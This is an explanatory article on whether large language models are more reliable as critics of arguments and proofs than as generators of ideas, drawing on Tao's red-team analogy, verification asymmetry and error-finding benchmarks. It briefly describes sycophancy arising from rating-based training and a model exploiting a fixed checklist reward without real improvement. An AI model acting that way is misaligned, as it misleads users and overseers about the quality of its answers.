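# How reliable large language models are as critics of arguments compared with generators of new ideas

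## What is claimed about language models as critics and as sources of new ideas?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In intellectual work, people use them as critics, asking them to find faults in an existing argument, proof or paper, and as generators, asking them to come up with an idea, argument or solution themselves. Many researchers think models are more helpful as critics than as generators.

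The best-known statement of that view is a post by the mathematician Terence Tao on the social network Mathstodon in late July 2025. The security writer the grugq (2025) reprinted its opening sentences in a newsletter on 29 July. Tao borrowed a distinction from cybersecurity, where a "blue team" builds a secure system and a "red team" looks for holes in it. He observed that many proposals for AI tools put them on the blue team. Because the tools are unreliable and opaque, he thought they might do better on the red team, criticising what human experts had built without replacing it. He already used them that way for his own drafts, code and slides, and for the post itself. The blogger Thomas (2026) states the same rule, "AIs identify problems and I fix them myself", in *How I use AI on this blog*.

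### Why a bad objection costs less than a bad component

Tao's reason is that errors affect the two teams differently. A blue team's product is only as strong as its weakest part. A good lock on the door achieves little if a window is open, and may do harm by giving false confidence. A red team's findings add up, so another tester who finds one more hole improves the result, even if the rest of that tester's reports are worthless. In *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*, qsort's summary of Tao's post includes the condition that experienced members have to filter what the unreliable ones produce.

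A short argument about prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide) makes the asymmetry concrete.

1. Every prime greater than 2 is odd.
2. So every odd number greater than 2 is prime.
3. Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers greater than 2.
4. So every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

Line 4 is Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742. Line 2 is false and can't be fixed, because 9 is odd but equals 3 × 3. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, cite the belief that all odd numbers are prime as an example of the elementary mistakes found in AI-generated mathematics. Line 3 has a smaller error, because 4 is not the sum of two odd numbers greater than 2. The author can fix this by treating 4 separately, as 2 + 2.

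If a model contributed line 2, the error in that line invalidates the whole argument. If the model only reviewed the argument, it might object that line 1 is wrong because 2 is an even prime. Line 1 covers only primes greater than 2, so the author rereads it and discards the objection, losing a few seconds.

If each step of a 20-step proof independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole proof has about a 36% chance of being right (0.95²⁰). If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a given fault, the chance that at least one notices it is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The second figure overstates the reviewers' reliability, because models trained on much the same text may well miss the same faults, and because it leaves out their wrong objections, which accumulate along with the right ones.

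However, an idea that a model suggests is as easy to discard as an objection, provided nobody builds on it before checking it. In an essay about the models of 2023, Tao remarked that even nonsensical AI-written mathematics often mentions relevant concepts, and that an expert can sometimes turn it into a correct and original argument. The asymmetry is therefore between output that goes straight into a product and output that a competent person screens first. People usually screen a model's criticism but often don't screen what it constructs. Suggestions still differ from objections in how long they take to screen. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from early 2026, Tao told the podcast host Patel that when the standard methods fail, a model can suggest "random things", and that chasing them down often wastes more time than it saves.

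Klowden and Tao's paper of March 2026 calls it relatively safe to have AI review human work for errors, but unsafe to trust it to build anything that a "red team" of checkers cannot verify. The red team may consist of people or of proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof written in a precise computer language. Tao follows this rule himself. In *Two more apps* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, he described having an AI agent write all the code for some visualisation apps. He gave five conditions that made this acceptable, including that small errors do little harm, that no larger body of code depends on the apps, and that he does not mind losing his skill in JavaScript. He advised against unrestricted use if any of the five is not met.

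### A separate claim about what is scarce

*Terence Tao* (2026), published on 6 March by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports other remarks that Tao made at a conference. He judged current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because they now save more time than they waste. In OpenAI's paraphrase, he finds them useful assistants but not peers, and values them more for scanning known methods and literature than for deep original ideas.

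In the interview with Patel, Tao said that AI has driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", much as the internet did for communication, and that the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. People can now produce thousands of theories for one scientific problem, while journals report large numbers of AI-generated submissions and human reviewers cannot keep up. In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao describes the same change as a shift from an era of proof scarcity to one of proof abundance.

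The 2025 post is about the risk of relying on a model's ideas, while the remarks on how easily models produce ideas are about supply. Either claim could be true without the other. If nine in ten of a model's ideas were excellent, ideas would be plentiful, but it would still be reckless to rest a long proof on an unchecked one. An expert could also benefit from a model's objections, which take no effort to discard, even if models produced no ideas at all.

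Neither claim implies that models are more accurate when they criticise than when they invent. The 2025 advice holds even if most of a model's criticisms are wrong, as long as someone competent filters them. The shortage of checking means that good checking would be valuable, but it doesn't show whether language models can do it. Tao's remark about deep original ideas comes closest to a judgement of the models' ability, but it was made public in OpenAI's wording.

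The claim about supply also goes out of date quickly. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) recounts a post of 21 June in which Tao reported that AI was finishing almost all the formalisation tasks in one number theory project within hours. Weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had taken weeks to claim and finish the same tasks, which consist of translating mathematics into Lean. This kind of checking had become much faster, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. A model that allowed a to be zero could produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. By September Tao was worrying about another shortage, this time of good open problems. Willison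 (2026) quotes him as saying that people are using them up "in a non-renewable fashion".

### How a model produces text, and what training on ratings does

Given the text so far, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of human writing.

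That first stage doesn't check the text against the facts about odd numbers. A model may still produce true statements about them, since its training text contains many, but it is trained only to produce text that resembles what it was trained on. Klowden and Tao say this creates a particular danger. Experienced mathematicians often detect a bad proof by its "smell" before they find the error, but a model's flawed proof can lack that smell because it closely resembles a correct one.

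Developers then train the model further on human ratings. Usually a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. This rewards the answers raters prefer, which are not always the true ones. For example, the person who wrote the four lines above might well prefer a review that praised them. One possible result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear even when that makes its answers less accurate. Developers also use rewards that need no rater, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or whether Lean accepts a proof. These rewards work far better for mathematics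 and code than for judging which conjecture deserves a year's work.

### How to score a critic, and what counts as new

Scoring a critic requires an answer key, an independent record of which steps or claims in a text are wrong. For the argument about primes, the key lists lines 2 and 3. Suppose a model returns a review (a set of objections) saying that line 1 is wrong because 2 is even, that line 2 is wrong because 9 is not prime, and that line 4 does not follow from lines 2 and 3. Only the objection to line 2 is correct. The other two are false objections, because line 1 is true and line 4 does follow from lines 2 and 3, even though those lines are false.

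Recall is the share of the real faults that the critic finds, here one of two, or 50%. Precision is the share of its objections that are correct, here one of three, or 33%. A critic that objected only to line 2 would have the same recall and 100% precision. One that objected to every line would have 100% recall and 50% precision, beating the first review on both measures without distinguishing sound lines from faulty ones. Its precision would be that high only because half the lines are faulty. In a paper with 100 steps and two faults, objecting to every step would give 2% precision. Both measures also count the faults in lines 2 and 3 equally, although one is fatal and the other can be repaired with a sentence.

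New ideas can seldom be checked against a known answer. Tao pointed out to Patel that Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, and that it became more accurate only through Kepler's later work. A referee who judged the two models on accuracy in Copernicus's lifetime would have wrongly chosen Ptolemy's. Tao argued that whether an idea is fruitful depends partly on what others later do with it, so nobody can grade it in isolation.

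Novelty is the degree to which an idea is absent from earlier work. *Generative AI and Argument Creativity* (Vigeant, 2024) adopts the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person or program that produces them and ideas that are new in history. Research needs the second kind. A new idea may still be false or useless. Asked for a result about primes, a generator might return the four lines above. It might also return Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is true and useful but more than two thousand years old, or the sum of two particular hundred-digit primes, which is true and almost certainly new but of no interest.

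### Three comparisons that people confuse

"Models are better critics than generators" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

It may mean that a model criticises more accurately than it invents. This is hard to test because the two scores depend on how hard the examiner makes each task. Seeing that 9 refutes line 2 takes a moment, while no one has proved Goldbach's conjecture, so nearly everyone is a better critic than generator on that pair of tasks. A fairer test keeps the problem fixed and compares a model's own solutions with its judgement of proposed solutions. One such measure is the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when it uses its own judgement to select among them.

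The comparison may instead mean that models do better relative to human experts at one task than at the other. The guide *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician* (2026) warns readers not to trust Claude to prove anything nontrivial correctly, but its author finds Claude more accurate than the author at keeping track of signs in a calculation. Tao told Patel that on small tasks he and the models catch each other's errors, and called it "about a tie". The result also depends on which experts the models are compared with. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. The system slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, noted that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one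 of these results in a few months. The team members were not experts in many of the areas, but they got comparable results in a day or two.

Or the sentence may mean that criticism helps a person more than new ideas do, which depends on what the person already knows. Phillips reports that AI criticism of analyses by the charity evaluator GiveWell worked best on well-researched interventions that GiveWell had studied less, such as those against syphilis. It worked poorly on insecticide-treated bed nets, which GiveWell had studied at length. This is in tension with the 2025 argument, because the people best able to reject an AI's bad objections often have the least need for its help in finding good ones.

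How often a model is right can be a poor guide to how useful it is. As a critic, a model may catch every mistake that a good student would catch and still be no help to the author of a serious paper. As a source of new ideas, it can be useful even if it usually fails. Tao told Patel that in systematic trials on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the AI tools of early 2026 succeeded on any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. Yet AI had by then helped to solve about fifty of the roughly 1,100 problems, because a program can attempt all of them and people can keep the successes. In his July post, Tao credited an AI with first discovering the "zeta process", a random process on the whole numbers that gives a quick solution to another Erdős problem.

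### Whether criticism and invention come apart at all

All of this rests on the assumption that criticising and creating are different activities. Tao makes the same assumption in a passage from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Willison, in which he expects people to do the creative parts of large collaborations and AI to do most of the technical work. Some argumentation theorists, who study how people reason with and against one another, reject this division. In the traditional view, as Vigeant describes it, an arguer first invents a thesis and reasons, then uses a separate set of skills to analyse and evaluate them. She ​challenges this view by citing Sharon Bailin, who argued in 1987 that assessment is rarely mechanical and requires "an imaginative contribution on the part of the assessor".

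The argument about primes supports Bailin's view on a small scale. Line 2 doesn't mention 9, so the critic has to think of it. Arguments without formal rules demand more, since a critic may need to think of a rival explanation, or of a person who would reject a premise and why. Vigeant draws on Michael Baumtrog's view that this requires enough relevant considerations for and against, of sufficiently different kinds, each given its proper weight. She concludes that a model can make the human arguer more creative by playing the audience and raising the replies that reasonable people would raise.

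Tao's point about risk still holds despite the objection, because a wrong counterexample is easy to discard however much imagination went into it. The two tasks also still differ in what they produce, since an objection responds to an existing text and an idea need not. But the objection does cast doubt on the belief that a model could be consistently strong at one task and weak at the other. If finding a fault sometimes takes invention, a model with few deep ideas should also miss the objections that depend on them, while easily catching slips like the one in line 3.

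## Is checking an argument easier than producing one?

Filling in a sudoku grid may take half an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Factoring is similar. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. For well-chosen numbers of several hundred digits, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, yet any laptop can check a proposed pair at once.

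P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is at least as hard as every problem in NP. So if they are right, no program can solve all large grids quickly, though a program can check a filled grid quickly.

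In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei extends the idea beyond puzzles. Building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Checking is sometimes harder than producing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

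Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An examiner who has the answers can mark a mathematics competition entry at a glance, and good test cases make a program similarly quick to check. How hard a text is to check therefore depends partly on what the checker already has, and a critic of a new argument has no answer key.

Wei infers from this that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the verifier's law. His evidence is that models have so far solved nearly all the popular benchmarks, which are easy to check. This is suggestive at best, since he adds that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. But if the law is roughly right, the critic's advantage on tasks that are easy to check won't last long, because developers can use the check as a reward to train a better generator.

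### Why an essay is harder to check than a sudoku

The rules of sudoku list the few ways a grid can be wrong, but there is no such list for an essay. Suppose one of an essay's 40 factual claims is false, and the rest of the argument depends on it. The author made the mistake in a single sentence, but a reader who doesn't know where it is has to look up about 20 claims on average to find it. Calling a similar essay sound would require checking all 40, which takes more than three hours at five minutes a claim. Wei cites Brandolini's law, a half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it.

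One fault is enough to defeat a proof, but showing that a proof is sound requires checking every step. Once someone has found a fault, such as the 9 that refuted a line in the argument about primes, others can often confirm it quickly. Finding it can be hard, however. To refute Goldbach's conjecture, a critic would need an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. A computer could confirm a counterexample of moderate size, but in nearly three centuries nobody has found one or shown that none exists.

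Checking can be as easy as doing a multiplication or as hard as solving an open problem. The comparison with sudoku fits best when someone has already pointed to the suspected fault.

### How to measure what a model gains from its own judgement

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal definition of the generation-verification gap. For a given question, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y, and let u(y) be the true quality of that answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without any selection, the expected quality of the model's answers is the sum of p(y)u(y) over all possible answers. Now the model scores each answer itself, and a rule turns the score into a weight w(y). The rule might give a weight of 1 to answers that score at least 8 out of 10 and a weight of 0 to the rest. For that question, the gap is

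Σ p(y)w(y)u(y) / Σ p(y)w(y) − Σ p(y)u(y)

and researchers average it over all the questions. The first term is the expected quality after selection.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and when it checks its own answers, it keeps 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones (these figures are invented). Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of the kept answers are correct. The gap is the increase from 40% to 64%, or 24 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides this gain by the room for improvement. Here that is 24 / 60, or 40%.

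A positive gap means that the model's scores carry some information about which of its answers are better, not that the model judges more accurately than it answers. Suppose another invented model answers correctly 90% of the time, and its check passes 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The check gives the right verdict on only 78% of the answers, whereas approving everything would be right on 90%. Yet keeping only the answers that pass still raises the share of correct answers from 90% to about 95%.

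A model can judge well and still have a gap of zero. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, even a perfect check has nothing better to select. The measure also applies to whole answers, usually the model's own. A critic of someone else's paper has to say which step fails and why, which a score out of 10 doesn't show.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of checking, but larger models did benefit. When a model explained its reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train it. When some models checked the answers of others, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because the mistakes of stronger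 generators are harder to detect.

Their sudoku results were less intuitive. The check should have been easy because the puzzles were only four squares by four, but checking helps only a model that can carry it out. The version of Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) solved about 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from checking. The 72-billion version solved about 9% unaided and about 26% after selection.

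The same models gained less than one percentage point on 3,610 trivia questions, although the largest answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking its answer helps little.

They also trained models repeatedly on answers the models themselves had selected. The benefit ran out after two or three rounds, while the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct fell. The team suspects that the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely produced. If so, having a model select from its own outputs is a poor way to find new ideas, which are likely to be among the rarer ones.

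### The same model at both tasks

The models in those experiments are now old, and a study of newer ones reached a different conclusion about facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played in 2013, and it answered correctly 50% of the time. When the question included a score, the model accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If one person proposes the true score and another a false one, the model accepts only the true score about 70% of the time, only the false score about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

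The model's accuracy at checking averages 84% (the mean of 80% and 88%), but comparing that with its 50% accuracy at producing scores exaggerates the difference. Random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct score. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 100, the 84% becomes 68, while the 50% barely changes. The model was still better at checking, but by 18 points instead of 34. The result also depends on how plausible the false answers are. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London".

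To find out how the difference arises, the researchers made up 150 facts, such as the name of an imaginary drug for an imaginary disease, and trained eight smaller models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. After the researchers replaced some answers with new ones, the models produced the new answers but accepted both the old and the new as true.

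Commercial models showed the same behaviour slightly. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later. So models sometimes seem to judge a claim by its familiarity instead of checking it. A model used as a critic could therefore approve an outdated claim in a paper because the claim appeared often in its training data.

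Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough to be equally good at both tasks. That seems inconsistent with an accuracy of 41%, unless the models had hardly seen the other facts. A simpler explanation may be that Song's models chose among their own answers, while GPT-5.4 was shown the true score. A model can't select a right answer it never produces, but it may recognise one that someone else supplies. The basketball test is closer to ordinary criticism, in which a person supplies the text.

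*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking is easier than producing in fiction, where there is no answer key. Two small Qwen3 models each wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair of their own stories and kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the selected stories to unselected ones more than half the time, even with only two drafts to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the bigger model.

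The next experiment makes it less likely that GPT-5.2 merely shares the small models' taste. The team trained the smaller model further, using the preferences of a frozen copy as the reward, and people preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. This worked because the team added a new criterion every 100 training steps. When they trained a model against a fixed checklist, its score rose almost to the maximum, but its stories showed no consistent improvement over the original's. The model's judgement was good enough for choosing between drafts but easy to exploit as a fixed standard. Choosing the better of two stories is also a much smaller task than explaining what is wrong with one.

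Some older evidence suggests the opposite. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that a model's ability to generate may exceed its understanding of what it generates, unlike the usual pattern in people. Their experiments with text and images supported this, though the results varied by task. The models they tested are long out of date, but the idea is still plausible because the first stage of training consists entirely of producing text. Davidson and colleagues think the paradox concerns a different class of task from their own. They distinguish between recalling facts, solving problems whose solutions can be checked, and producing work that people judge by taste. A model might be better at checking in one of these and better at producing in another. They leave open why the direction of the gap varies.

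### Judging an objection and thinking of one

A model asked what is wrong with an argument has to come up with the objections itself, so writing an objection is partly generation. Judging whether a particular line is wrong is a different task from listing everything wrong with the argument.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured that difference on a simple task. They gave models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model judged whether each word fitted the rule, one word at a time, and in the other it listed all the words that fitted. Both versions were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. GPT-5.1, answering without reasoning first, scored 0.93 when judging and 0.67 when listing.

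The models did understand the rules. When three of the smaller Qwen models were asked to write a short program that applied the rule, running it on the words gave an F1 of at least 0.98. They had trouble applying the rule to every word in one pass. Reasoning before the answer nearly removed the difference in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, presumably because they could then go through the words one at a time. A critic can also go through a text step by step if it knows what to look for, such as a wrong sign in a calculation, but a program can't apply a rule as open-ended as "anything wrong with this argument".

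Writing software tests is closer to open-ended criticism. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the output the test's author expects. On 164 programming problems, Qwen2.5 models judged whether given programs were correct with an F1 between 0.74 and 0.90. The tests they wrote for the same problems rejected about 94% or more of the wrong programs but, much like a critic that objects to every line, also rejected most of the correct ones, accepting only 19% to 42%.

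Most of these bad tests ran without crashing but expected the wrong output. The researchers replaced the wrong outputs with those of a program known to be correct. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the tests that then passed a check against that program still caught about 95% of wrong programs. So the model was good at choosing inputs that expose mistakes but bad at working out what a correct program would return. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier software research in which the expected outputs in generated tests reflected a misreading of the specification.

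The table gives F1 scores for two commercial models. "Producing" means listing the words or writing the tests. The test results come from a sample of 80 problems.

| Task and model | Judging, no reasoning | Producing, no reasoning | Judging, with reasoning | Producing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Words, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
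| Software tests, GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Software tests, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Reasoning helped Opus a great deal with software tests, but it didn't help GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's drop from 0.56 to 0.48 is small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 models could get round the problem by producing many candidates and then judging each one. They pooled ten lists from each model and had the same model filter the pool. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the right words, and the filtered result was no better than a single list at three of the four model sizes and only marginally better at the fourth. Models that had judged well when the researchers chose the candidates did little better than chance on their own suggestions. A model that criticises other people's work well may therefore not filter its own ideas equally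 well.

### Faults that are not on the page

An argument can also fail because of something it leaves out. For example, a report might argue that a tutoring scheme works because pupils' marks rose after it began, without mentioning that the exam became easier that year. Every sentence in the report could be true, so a critic who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested for faults of this kind using answer keys that listed words with a given meaning. They added two wrong words to some keys, removed two right words from others, and asked models to correct them. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model caught 86% of the added words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unwarranted additions for each key that was already complete. Some of those may have been real synonyms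 that the reference dictionary lacked.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on the 15-word lists, where a rule settles every case. The model caught 94% of the added words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the keys with nothing wrong and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for added words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

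A reviewer can check each word on a list, but to notice that a word is missing, they have to think of it themselves, even if they could judge any single word perfectly. Chen and colleagues show that nobody can certify that a list is complete without going through all the candidates or having some independent guarantee, such as knowing how many items there should be. This holds for people as well as for models.

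The team saw a similar pattern in a school assessment system with 43,227 scored items, where a model wrote the answer keys and then reviewed them. Among the errors in the keys, missing answers outnumbered wrong inclusions by 316 to 33. Over successive rounds of review, wrong inclusions decreased and missing answers increased. These counts are weak evidence, because they come from an automatic grader that confirmed its own failing verdicts on such items only 25% of the time. Still, they illustrate the risk that repeatedly revising a draft in response to a model's objections could remove false statements without adding missing considerations.

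Word lists are very different from arguments, and a model may be more useful for finding what an essay leaves out than these figures suggest. Extra suggestions do little harm if the author can quickly tell which ones matter. The experiment is mainly a reason not to assume that an essay is complete because a model finds nothing missing.

### Why the same critic can be useful for a draft and poor at filtering ideas

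How useful a critic's approval is depends on how many of the things it examines are good in the first place. Let b be the share that are good, t the share of good ones that the critic passes and f the share of bad ones that it passes. Then the share of good ones among those passed is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

A hypothetical critic passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. If half of 1,000 ideas are good, it passes 400 good ones and 50 bad ones, so 89% of the ideas it passes are good. If only 2% are good, it passes 16 good ones and 98 bad ones, so only 14% of those it passes are good, even though its pass rates for good and bad ideas haven't changed.

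The filter is still useful, because it leaves a person with 114 ideas to read instead of 1,000 and loses only four of the 20 good ones. Whether that is enough depends on how long each idea takes to examine. At ten minutes each, 114 ideas take about 19 hours. If each one needs a month of experiments, they take more than nine years of work, and the filter hasn't shortened the list enough.

Suppose the same critic instead reviews an expert's draft containing 200 claims, ten of them wrong. It objects to nine of the ten wrong claims and to 38 of the 190 sound ones. Only 19% of its objections are correct, about as bad as its record on the mass-produced ideas. But the author can probably dismiss most of the 38 false objections within a minute each, and learns of nine real mistakes. This is Tao's argument about red teams with numbers added, and it holds only if the author can tell which objections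 are false.

If only 2% of ideas are good, the critic would have to pass about 1.6% of bad ideas, instead of 10%, for half of the ideas it passes to be good. A second critic with the same error rates would raise the share of good ideas among those passed from 14% to 57%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Asking the same model twice is unlikely to achieve that, since it may well misjudge the same ideas again.

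An exact check works much better, even when successes are as rare as they were for AI on the Erdős problems. When Lean can check the proofs and the formal statement matches the problem, almost no false proofs pass. If 2% of the proofs were correct, and the check passed 80% of those and 0.1% of the incorrect ones, about 94% of the proofs it passed would be correct. No check of that kind exists for a proposed research project or a philosophical thesis.

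## Can models find the mistake in a proof or a chain of reasoning?

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to score a critic, because experts can usually agree on which step of a proof is wrong. Criticizing a proof involves four tasks, and a model may be good at one and bad at another. For the earlier argument about primes, a critic could give a verdict (the argument is wrong), locate the first wrong step (line 2), explain the fault (9 is odd but not prime) and repair what can be repaired (by treating 4 separately in line 3). A correct verdict is weak evidence that the critic can do the other three, since a critic that objects to everything would also reject every flawed proof.

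The first studies were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without being told whether it was right. They struggled, and sometimes their answers got worse. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. Models generally failed to find mistakes, even in clear-cut cases, but were much better at correcting them when told where the mistakes were, so the difficulty was mostly in locating the error.

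Those models are long out of date. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a range of models often detected and corrected errors planted in their reasoning. However, a planted error may be easier for a model to detect than one of its own, because the model did not generate it as a plausible next step. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution, even when given a correct solution.

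### How a wrong step gets past a reader

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a short example of a solution written by a small Qwen model. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Here is the model's solution, slightly condensed.

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
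4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

Step 3 is wrong, even though the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180° and 180 − 208 is −28. The symmetry means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given the right answer, 152. A critic who checks only the arithmetic will find no error, and step 4 follows validly from step 3.

A critic could notice that cos 208° is negative while cos 28° is positive, which shows that the answer is wrong but not which step caused the error. To find that step, the critic has to test the formula in step 3 on an easy angle. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from 2024, tried 30°, found that cos 150° is −√3/2 while cos 30° is √3/2, and correctly identified step 3 as the first error.

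Errors are harder to find in harder proofs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, describe a flawed solution to the last problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution shows that a certain set of numbers S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as proof that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The stronger claim might still be true of S, but the solution doesn't prove it. To catch this error, a critic has to compare what was proved earlier with what the later lemma assumes. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every step after a wrong claim can be locally valid, so a surface reading doesn't reveal the error.

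In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found two common patterns in how model critics approved flawed proofs. Sometimes the critic repeated the flawed reasoning word for word and approved it. At other times it noticed a gap, invented the missing argument and approved the proof as though the author had written it. Filling gaps this way could help an author, but it makes the model bad at checking proofs.

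Models can also fail to notice that a proof leaves out a case, as the experiments with word lists would suggest. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that was supposed to cover every real number that is not an even integer, but left out numbers slightly above an even integer, such as 2.1. The open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step, while human experts caught the omission.

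### Locating the wrong step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution correct. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the candidate solutions because no three of five annotators agreed. Annotators found the work difficult even with a reference solution. The first three all agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set of problems.

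Checking the final answer isn't enough to find mistakes in the reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they marked a wrong step in 3.5% of those from the school exercises and 52% of those from the hardest set.

On that set, GPT-4o located the first error in 45% of the flawed solutions and objected to 34% of the sound ones. The small reasoning model o1-mini located 75% of the first errors and objected to only 8% of the sound solutions. On the school exercises, o1-mini located 89% and objected to 2%. These results date from December 2024, when o1-mini already averaged an F1 score of 87.9 out of 100 across the four sets. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. ProcessBench is now effectively saturated, so a high score on it is weak evidence of a current model's ability.

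Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify as a harder replacement. They took 80 problems from recent competitions, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them, and kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Experts spent over 500 hours marking every step, and counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error, even when the step itself was valid. Under this rule, line 4 of the argument about primes counts as wrong, so a critic who objected to it would be marked correct even if the reason given was bad.

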